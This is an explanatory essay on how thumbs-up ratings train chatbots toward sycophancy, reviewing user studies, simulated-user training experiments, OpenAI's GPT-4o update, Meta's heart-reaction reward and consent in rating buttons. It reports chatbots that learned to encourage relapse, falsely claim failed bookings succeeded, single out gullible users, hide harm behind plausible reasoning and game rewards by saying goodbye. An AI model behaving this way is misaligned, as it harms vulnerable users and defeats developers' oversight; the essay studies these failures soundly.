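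For the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table gives the effect of the agreeing version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Quality of the answer | Would use it again |
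|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Trust in the responder's competence and integrity also rose, by between 0.43 and 0.68 points. "Willing to repair" combines apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The difference also appeared in letters to the other person in the dispute, where 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

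So people gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to mend the quarrel. One possible reason for this effect is that the agreeing replies mentioned the other person less often. Participants also don't seem to have recognised these replies as flattery. They called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical one.

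Such answers were common in tests from 2025. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Newer models may well do better.

The gap in perceived quality is modest, at about half a point in the live chat. In that experiment, the critical version of GPT-4o disapproved of everyone's behaviour, and nobody checked who was at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably in the right and marked the critical answer down for good reason. The imagined disputes are better evidence of how users rate harmful validation, because there the agreeing reply at least contradicted a clear outside verdict.

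The experiments also compared only approval with disapproval, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. The experiments therefore can't show how people would rate a reply that validates the feeling without endorsing the account, like the second reply to Dana. Such a reply might close much of the gap. In the first experiment, a friendly tone alone changed neither how right people felt nor how highly they rated the answer, but sounding friendly isn't the same as acknowledging someone's distress.

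### Endorsement that raters miss

*What Users Cannot See*, a later study by Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), examines replies that mix comfort with agreement. GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models then scored 8,930 of the replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing. Soothing means comforting the person and saying their feelings are understandable. Reframing means offering another way to see what happened. Endorsing means agreeing with the person's view of causes and blame, or heightening the emotion.

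Soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), which supports the clinical advice that a reply can comfort someone without agreeing with them. Both personas soothed more than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the reverse. The friend was also 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist to state a guess about other people's motives or how things would turn out as if it were a fact.

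To test whether ordinary readers would notice these behaviours, the researchers asked 94 American adults to look for them, with about three people rating each reply. Two raters from a university counselling programme had independently coded 60 of the 90 replies. Where both had marked a form of endorsement, the majority of lay raters identified it in only 18 of 30 cases, or 60% (95% confidence interval, 42% to 75%), compared with 86% for soothing. When the trained raters agreed that a form of endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed with them 86% of the time.

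Suppose lay raters make 100 such checks, and endorsement is present in 30 of them. They would catch 18, miss 12, and raise about 10 false alarms among the other 70. Of the roughly 72 cases they judged free of endorsement, one in six would contain it. The researchers had also told these raters what to look for, which is more help than users get before giving a thumbs up or thumbs down.

The same people rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, so they didn't mark the friend down for its extra endorsement. They noticed some difference in style, since they correctly guessed which persona had written a reply 48% of the time, when chance would give 33%.

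The trained raters had trouble with endorsement too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing. The 30 cases they both marked may have been the obvious ones, and lay raters might miss even more of the subtle ones. Endorsement may also be partly a matter of opinion, so "missed" could be too strong a word. Endorsing can also be the right response, for instance to someone whose employer really has treated them unfairly.

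The equal ratings do not necessarily contradict the preference for agreement that Cheng and colleagues found, because the two comparisons were quite different. The friend and the therapist differed only in degree, and the therapist offset its lower endorsement with slightly more comfort, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared full agreement with open disapproval. The lay raters were also reading about strangers' troubles, so they had no stake in hearing that the ex-boyfriend was to blame. It seems plausible that people like endorsement in their own conversations but are mostly indifferent to it in other people's.

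### A reward model that is nearly neutral

Sharma and colleagues also found that a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither encouraged nor discouraged distortion. To test this, they had Claude write 3,600 artificial conversations, each ending with a message that invited a distorting answer, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each.

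The test, called best-of-N, takes N of the answers, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and counts how often that answer is distorting. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. The share of distorting answers among the winners would therefore rise with N if the model scored them above other answers, and fall if it scored them below. The share did not change substantially as N grew.

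The model's neutrality on average is a better result than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, since a reward model trained on those ratings alone might have favoured distorting answers. But a model that is neutral on average doesn't protect against such answers either, and in some cases this one preferred them.

Some of those cases raise doubts about the label. In one, a divorcing father wrote that his eight-year-old was crying in her room after throwing her homework, and asked what to do that night. The answer labelled as distorting told him to wait ten or fifteen minutes, sit with her, let the homework go and look for a therapist. The other gave broadly similar advice but told him that he knew his daughter best and asked several questions about his own instincts. The reward model gave the first answer 1.85 and the second 1.23. If those scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply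 a 65% chance that people would pick the first answer, and many readers would probably agree with that choice.

The grader was also noisy, sometimes giving opposite grades to otherwise identical advice because one version added "but you know best". More importantly, "distortion" in this study includes giving a struggling person direct instructions, which isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that in an acute crisis immediate safety should come before the user's autonomy. High ratings for distorting conversations may therefore overstate how much people like answers that hurt them, because some of the answers counted as distorting were just decisive.

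### One answer, different ratings

Even a perceptive rater's rating depends partly on things outside the answer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a strong emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, told people which kind they had, and let them text for five minutes.

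Of the 944 people in the final analysis, 529 talked to a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6. Those who had wanted a human found the chatbot less empathetic, less enjoyable and less satisfying than those who had asked for a chatbot did. Yet an AI judge gave the chatbot's messages to the two groups practically the same empathy scores (p = 0.98). Participants rated chatbots clearly higher than human partners only if they had asked for a chatbot.

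The study randomized which partner people got but not which one they preferred, and people who chose the chatbot already thought differently about it. For example, they expected much less judgment from it than from a human. The lower ratings could therefore reflect either disappointment or existing scepticism about AI. This hardly matters for preference data, because in both cases the rating varies with the rater while the empathy offered stays the same. In the formula from the previous section, this is a change in b, presumably with no change in v.

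One experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows the effect even more directly, because the text was identical. Participants rated a reply's quality 0.64 points higher if they believed a person had written it, which is more than the 0.46 points that agreement added in the live chat.

A user who wanted to call her sister at three in the morning but had to settle for a chatbot might give a very good answer a low rating. Another user who has come to rely on the chatbot might give the same answer a thumbs up. Both ratings are honest, but a developer who compared them would learn mostly about the users.

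People's ratings can also differ from their later choices. After the five-minute chat, Shi and colleagues asked people whom they would prefer to talk to next time. Among those who had talked to a chatbot, 70.1% chose a chatbot, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect also held for people who had wanted a human, even though they had rated the chatbot lower. In another study, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans when the conversations were personal. A company that counts return visits as approval would be wrong about some of these people.

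### Ratings given in a crisis

Sharma and colleagues found that vulnerability rose more steeply than attachment, dependence or deference to the chatbot, with moderate cases reaching about 4% of the rated conversations by November 2025. More of the rated conversations concerned personal subjects, but this explains only part of the rise, because distortion and signs of risk such as vulnerability also became more common within those subjects.

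The rise sped up around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it built up over several months, and the new models alone should have caused a sudden jump. The researchers think it unlikely that users' lives had become harder. The remaining explanations are that users became more open and that the mix of users who give ratings changed.

However, they report thumbs-up rates by type of distortion, not by the user's vulnerability, and we can't infer one from the other. Suppose that, whatever the answer, vulnerable users press thumbs up 90% of the time and everyone else 79%. If vulnerable users account for 4% of conversations but half of the distorting ones, the distorting conversations would get 84.5% thumbs up, against 79.4% overall. Users would appear to like distortion even though it had no effect on either group's ratings.

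The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose vulnerable users approve 60% of ordinary answers and 75% of distorting ones, while everyone else approves 80% of both. If half of the distorting conversations come from vulnerable users, those conversations would average 77.5% approval, slightly below the overall rate. Vulnerable users' strong preference for distorting answers would then look like a mild dislike.

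The other three studies don't isolate ratings given in an acute crisis either. Cheng and colleagues chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to spare participants distress, and they checked traits such as age, personality and experience with AI. The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study judged replies to other people's posts. Shi and colleagues accepted any significant emotional experience, including happy ones.

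Extrapolating from these groups to someone like Dana is reasonable but uncertain. The psychological mechanisms in the previous section suggest that her preference for confirmation would be stronger than average. But a severely depressed user might give everything a thumbs down, or not rate at all.

An experiment that could settle the question would be hard to justify, because it would randomly assign suicidal or psychotic people to a chatbot that endorses their beliefs. It would be safer to use existing records to compare thumbs-up rates for distorting and ordinary conversations, separately for vulnerable users and other users. Anthropic could calculate these four rates without collecting new data, because its classifiers have already graded the same rated conversations for both distortion and vulnerability.

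## What happens when a model is trained on such ratings?

A chatbot trained on users' approval tends to learn harmful answers if those answers can win approval. In simulations, it can learn to give them only to the users who reward them. The evidence from commercial chatbots is less clear. OpenAI and Meta have both trained on real users' ratings and reported side effects, but neither has published how the training affected answers to people in crisis.

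### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues first posted their experiment in November 2024 and used small models of that time. Most runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta whose earlier safety training kept it well behaved in nearly all the test conversations. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations in four settings:

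- **Therapy talk.** The user describes a temptation, such as gambling, drugs, theft or violence, and wants encouragement to give in.
- **Advice on actions.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Bookings.** The user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error.
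- **Political questions.** The user's wording gives away an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

A language model also played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10 as that user would. The researchers had first asked it to give an occasional thumbs up or thumbs down, as real people do, but models did this badly. They instead counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They repeated the KTO training with fresh labels until the ratings stopped rising.

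Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and said it was proud of her. In the booking setting, the chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the advice setting, it left out the risks of harmful actions, and many more users went on to take them. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

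In these first runs, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. That is plausible for bookings, because no user can see the hidden error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy runs with a mixed population of users.

### Why 2% of users was enough

In the mixed runs, the chatbot received notes about each user, much like the memory feature in commercial products. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harm in conversations with them and behaved normally with the other 98%.

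In a run with 10% gameable users, the chatbot answered the same message differently depending on the notes about the user. A man who had been off methamphetamine for three days wrote that he was exhausted, feared losing his job and had some of the drug left in his car. When the notes called him overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take some, but when they called him willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it offered to help him get through the week without the drug.

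Hypothetical approval rates show why training leads to this split. Suppose independent users approve 80% of careful answers and 20% of encouraging ones, while gameable users approve 30% of careful answers and 90% of encouraging ones.

| Policy | Approval from independent users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
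| Encouraging with everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Adapts to cues about the user | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, the 2% would hardly matter, because encouraging everyone would lose most of the approval. Only the policy that adapts to the user gets the approval of both groups. Its overall lead is just 1.2 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook on a chart, but the training doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. Whenever the notes describe a gullible user, the encouraging answer gets approval three times as often as the careful one, so the model learns to give these users the encouraging answer.

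A small group can also supply far more of the training data than its size suggests. If a company trained on only the most enthusiastic sixteenth of conversations, and that sixteenth included every conversation with the 2% of users who are gameable, those users would provide 32% of the approved examples.

The word "gullible" might make gameable users too easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In one test, the only cue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than it had learned to exploit those described as gullible. In another test, they removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled after one message but had no trouble after two. When the opening messages were identical, it could work out the user's type only during the conversation and often got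 it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

However, half the users in these extra tests were gameable, which makes weak cues much more useful. With the approval rates above, encouragement gets more approval on average only if the user is at least 50% likely to be gameable. In an evenly mixed population, any cue that is slightly more common among gameable users is enough. When gameable users make up 2% of the population, the cue has to be 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. In real life, a favourite colour would rarely be that strong a cue, but Dana's messages might be, since few people who aren't delusional write that their router is sending messages about them.

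### When the model can't tell users apart

With weaker cues, training might make the chatbot more agreeable to everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested this with RLVER, a published system that trains a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users. In its standard pool, just under a quarter of the simulated users (24.6%) have a hidden wish to be told they aren't to blame. The researchers varied this share from zero to 50% and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They had it answer 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault and the other half not to be.

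Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. This figure stayed about the same after training with no validation-seekers in the pool. It rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the pool's share of validation-seekers, depending on which AI judge labelled the replies.

The model hadn't become worse at recognising fault, which the researchers showed with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of blameless posters whom the model endorses, and F the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and higher shares become positive numbers. Then:

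- discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Discrimination (d′) measures how differently the model treats blameless posters and those at fault. The criterion (c) measures its bias against endorsing anyone. The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.07. After training with half the rater pool seeking validation, c fell by 0.46 and d′ rose slightly, by 0.12, which corresponds to endorsing nearly four in five blameless posters and about half of those at fault.

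Asking for honesty hardly reduced the effect of training. The model's endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 11 percentage points when they asked it to say directly if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no such request. So people who did not want flattery still got some because other users had rewarded it.

When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted the validation-seekers, as in the earlier study. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than before training. This is the closest thing to a 2026 replication of the targeting result, and it suggests that which users get the harmful answers depends partly on how much the model can infer about them.

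When goals were hidden, the majority's reactions didn't stop the model from endorsing everyone. Doing so raises the average rating if the extra approval from users who seek endorsement outweighs the approval lost from other users. With seekers at 24.6% of users, this holds as long as each of the others loses less than about a third of what each seeker gains. Users who don't particularly want endorsement may not mind it much. The model also rarely challenged users during training, so there were few ratings that could show some would have preferred it.

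### Safety data and AI judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies and were surprised at how badly both worked. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of human comparisons between safer and less safe answers. The harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these datasets made up 75% of the training data. Safety examples can teach a model to refuse a stranger who asks for help with a crime while leaving its behaviour towards a lonely gambler almost unchanged, because the two conversations look so different that the model can satisfy both the safety data and the user ratings.

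The other remedy was a veto. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and removed the harmful ones. The researchers tried four versions:

- a plain question about whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully
- the same task with a list of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed
- the plain question again, but with the vetoed answers kept as examples of what not to do

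The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and using the harm score and negative examples together didn't give the sum of their separate benefits. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Users would soon have discovered that a booking didn't exist, but they are less likely to notice that a chatbot has talked them out of a trip to hide an error.

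Williams and colleagues found different failures in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle steering, so harmful conversations stayed in the data. In the booking setting, this happened even though the judge could see the failed tool calls and had been instructed that users couldn't see those calls and that hiding an error was deceptive.

In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the judge were much less harmful than the model's usual output, yet the model still learned to produce harmful ones from borderline cases that the judge classified as harmless. Suppose the judge removes every answer that tells a gambler to bet his savings. Among the remaining answers, "it's your decision, and you know yourself best" may consistently get more approval than "please don't go tonight". A model trained on that difference could learn to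 go further and produce the kind of answer that the judge had removed. If that is what happened, deleting the worst examples isn't enough, because the remaining ratings can still push the model toward harmful answers.

### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues also used public tests to measure the trained models' sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the user adds a guess to a quiz question, and the score depends on how much the guess changes the model's accuracy. In another, the user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics and says whether they like it or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model finishes sentences and the results are scored for offensiveness.

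Test scores often didn't change after training, even when every user had been gameable. With 2% gameable users, the therapy models scored about the same as the original model. None of the test questions comes from a dependent user who wants permission to gamble, so they lack the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data made the results more misleading, because it improved the scores while the model still encouraged harm in therapy conversations.

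The behaviour carried over to topics that the researchers had held back from training, and sometimes to other settings, so the tests didn't fail simply because it was confined to one topic. For example, a model trained only to advise on risky actions also lied about bookings.

Zhang and colleagues ran into a different version of this problem. One test of validation counted warm replies as validating even when they also told the poster what they had done wrong, so it measured warmth and missed the increase in endorsement. A test that separated users who were at fault from those who weren't, and included people who asked for honesty, detected the increase.

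Reading the model's reasoning may not help much in detecting harmful advice either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, the text almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). A reviewer who took the text at face value would conclude that the chatbot was trying to help.

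### How much can simulated users prove?

The main objection to these experiments is that language models played the users, so no real person rated anything. In most settings the same Llama model played both the user and the chatbot, so the chatbot may partly have learned to produce replies that Llama in particular rates highly. The ratings were also the only reward, except in the runs with safety data. Commercial developers combine ratings with other signals, which could limit the behaviour.

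Williams and colleagues concede that some details are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that turn out well. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Their main reply is that the simulation doesn't have to describe most users. If even a small minority rewards harmful answers, the 2% result suggests that a model could identify those users.

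That reply is fairly strong, though 2% is not obviously small. It is almost 30 times the 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users in whom OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening as the share shrank, but that doesn't establish what happens at 0.07%. But such users must be far more common in conversations about fear or persecution than across all of ChatGPT. The number of examples may also matter more than their percentage, and even 0.07% of ChatGPT's users meant more than half a million people a week.

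They also argue that a trial with real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful, since it would mean repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might learn to harm people. Instead they point to a 2024 user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. But misleading someone about a program is very different from encouraging a relapse, so the study supports the general mechanism more than the therapy result.

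### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case with real users is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving unacceptably, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

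Along with the thumbs reward, the update included other changes, including to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

Adding a useful signal, such as users' thumbs ratings, can cause training to favor flattering answers over careful ones. Suppose the main reward scores a careful answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one two points higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and thumbs have 10%, the careful answer wins by 0.7 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, even though the main reward still scores the careful answer one point higher.

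OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. If people's approval is biased towards flattery, a trial based on approval has the same bias as the reward and is poorly suited to catching the mistake.

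The New York Times later gave a somewhat different account. According to The Decoder's summary, a version of the model known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI had written that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both the company put the user data ahead of its testers' doubts.

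None of this isolates the thumbs reward as the cause. To do that, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change, and it has published no such comparison. The reward was added in late April, so it also can't explain trouble that began earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who had had "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

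OpenAI has since said that it uses ratings differently, but has given little detail. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now carry in training. Long-term satisfaction may also be a poor guide for someone like Dana, who could remain grateful to the chatbot for as long as the delusion lasts.

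The update was at least easy to notice, because ordinary users recognised the flattery and complained. If the same reward had changed the answers only for people with Dana's symptoms, the averages would hardly have moved, and those users would have been the least likely to object.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives clearer evidence of cause because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. They then gave the versions to randomly chosen users of the Meta AI assistant, with at least a million prompts for each.

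| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms. Only about one message in 1,000 got a heart to begin with, so it means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weak (p = 0.034), and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can supply many of them. The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger.

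The two versions trained on heart reactions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and their safety scores fell by similar amounts. They also learned to say goodbye more often. This is an example of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's message was unclear. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which could leave a distressed user without the invitation they need to say more.

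Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Vulnerable users are probably overrepresented in these conversations, but Han and colleagues didn't report results by the user's condition or measure how often the models endorsed false beliefs. Their examples suggest that the models mostly learned a warmer tone from the heart reward. For a user having a bad day, the reward model scored a reply that added encouragement and a list of support resources higher than one that ended by asking what was wrong. It was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it might not have distinguished a kind correction of Dana's belief from an equally kind confirmation.

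Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised refusals that were right. The team tried to clean the ratings by removing the relevant examples with a small safety classifier. This helped only marginally, and the team went back to relying on the separate safety reward, which it had trained on deliberately harmful requests. Those requests are very different from a frightened person's sincere question.

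Nie and colleagues give four reasons why Meta's character team used predicted thumbs only to choose training examples and not directly as a reward:

- Users often skip the thumbs up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have very different proportions of thumbs up and thumbs down from others, so the reward model can score the topic and ignore the quality.
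- The reward model relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

The last problem would matter a lot for Dana. If the chatbot had spent an hour agreeing with her, her evident relief could raise the score of whatever it said next.

Correcting the reward model might not be enough, because a chatbot also imitates its own earlier turns. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying them from the conversation histories it trained on. The experiment covered only emojis, but a history full of agreement could plausibly have a similar effect.

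## Does pressing the rating button amount to informed consent?

Pressing thumbs up sends the company the user's opinion and, in most of the big chatbots, the conversation around it. By the standards of research ethics this isn't informed consent, even when the user is calm, mainly because the button looks like a way to react to an answer but also sends the transcript. Distress makes the problem worse.

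The companies do disclose this. The table gives the consumer terms, as of 2026, from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and, for a companion app, Replika's *Privacy Policy*.

| Chatbot | What the company may take with a rating | How long it may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation, even after the user has opted out of training | No period given |
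| Claude | The entire conversation, including any content and custom styles | Up to 5 years |
| Gemini | The feedback and context that includes the last 24 hours of chats, even with the activity setting off | Up to 3 years |
| Replika | The feedback, and separately "small portions" of messages | Up to 1 year, until anonymized |

All four companies may train on what they collect this way. For ChatGPT and Gemini, this applies even if the user had earlier opted out of training. Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting stops Google from training on a user's future chats, but sending feedback makes the past day's chats available for training, and trained staff review them.

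The companies also take some steps to protect the user's identity. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses the feedback and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the account, and OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in its training data.

### A rating at 2:40 in the morning

Suppose that Martin, a ChatGPT user, opted out of training eight months ago. One night at 2:40 he writes that he has decided to kill himself. He also writes about his brother, who has stopped answering his calls, and the stepfather who beat them both. The chatbot responds seriously and asks him to ring someone who can come over. He rings his sister and presses thumbs up while he waits for her.

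Martin's rating, unlike Dana's, is accurate. The answer helped him, and a developer could learn something useful from the rating. But an accurate rating doesn't show that he agreed to share the conversation, so the problem of consent would remain even if every rating from a person in crisis were reliable.

The usual standard for consent comes from the Belmont Report (1979), a statement of research ethics by a US national commission. It divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. This standard is a fair comparison for rating buttons, whether or not the law requires chatbot companies to meet it, because Anthropic, for example, lists research and the study of user behaviour among its uses of feedback.

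The commission says researchers should usually tell volunteers about the procedure, its purpose, its risks and expected benefits, and their right to ask questions and withdraw at any time. It suggests giving as much detail as a "reasonable volunteer" would need, meaning someone who knows that taking part isn't necessary for their own care and is deciding whether to help advance knowledge.

A help page from OpenAI shows a ChatGPT feedback form with a notice that the company may use the current chat to train models. If Martin notices and reads this, he learns what his chat may be used for. He would probably also want to know whether a person might read what he wrote about his stepfather, how long the company will keep it, whether he can get it back, and whether his opt-out still applies.

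Replika explains its buttons less fully. On its help page, it tells users that feedback helps "your Replika learn and improve over time", which suggests that a vote affects only the user's own companion. In its privacy policy, the company adds that it uses feedback to train its own safety algorithms and to improve the chatbot's performance in general.

Making the facts available doesn't ensure that people understand them. The Belmont Report makes investigators responsible for checking that people have understood, and this duty grows with the risk. It also warns that giving people too little time to think can impair their ability to make an informed choice. Chatbot companies mostly rely on documents that few people read. Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* calls privacy policies a deeply flawed way to communicate, because consumers struggle with the convoluted legal language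 and have to accept it anyway.

Even users who care about privacy and look for an answer can be unsure what the button does. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber asked whether the thumbs meant the company was using the data for training. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible after opting out, and that the help page doesn't clearly explain what happens to feedback given in ChatGPT. One thread can't show how common this confusion is.

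Of the requirements for informed consent, voluntariness is the one that pressing the button comes closest to meeting. Nobody threatens Martin or pays him, and the chatbot will keep answering even if he never rates anything. The commission cautions that an ordinary inducement can become undue influence when someone is especially vulnerable, and a person who feels that only the chatbot is listening may feel he owes it something. Replika encourages this feeling by inviting users to "show your Replika you really loved the message". Still, gratitude is a weak form of pressure and hardly amounts to coercion.

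Martin freely thanked the chatbot by pressing the rating button, and he may not know that he also donated the transcript. His only considered decision about training was to opt out. A later, more specific choice can reasonably override an earlier general one, for instance when someone who has opted out wants to report a fault and is happy to send the chat along. But the person has to know that they are making that choice.

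### Four abilities

Better information would help only someone who was able to use it. The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum described four abilities that make up decision-making capacity, and clinicians in many countries work from their account. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, point out that each ability is a matter of degree, whereas the judgment that someone has or lacks capacity is a yes or a no. Applied to Martin, the four look like this:

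- Expressing a choice. He can press a button, so he has this ability, although the press doesn't show which choice he meant to make.
- Understanding the relevant information. He could probably repeat a short notice in his own words. If nobody gave him one, his ignorance is no sign of incapacity.
- Appreciating what the information means for him. He would have to see that this particular conversation, with his brother in it, may be in a company's files in three years' time.
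- Reasoning with the information. He would have to weigh his privacy, and his brother's, against the chance of helping someone else.

Depression seems most likely to interfere with appreciation. Someone who is certain he'll be dead by the weekend can understand the words "up to five years" and still give them no weight. Jodi Halpern, one of the ethicists in the review by Hindmarch and colleagues, describes patients who can appear to deliberate but are so convinced of what their future holds that no evidence could change their minds. Carl Elliott thinks some depressed people appreciate a risk well enough but don't care what happens to them. They would pass a comprehension test, but he argues that we can't hold them accountable for agreeing to the risk.

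### How often capacity fails

Most depressed people in the studies did well when researchers tested their ability to consent to research. In one study described by Hindmarch and colleagues, 26 women being treated for major depression as outpatients scored on average 23.3 out of 26 for understanding, 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation and 6.5 out of 8 for reasoning. A few scored low on appreciation and reasoning. Twenty severely depressed inpatients also tended to score in the highest range, for both a riskier and a safer study.

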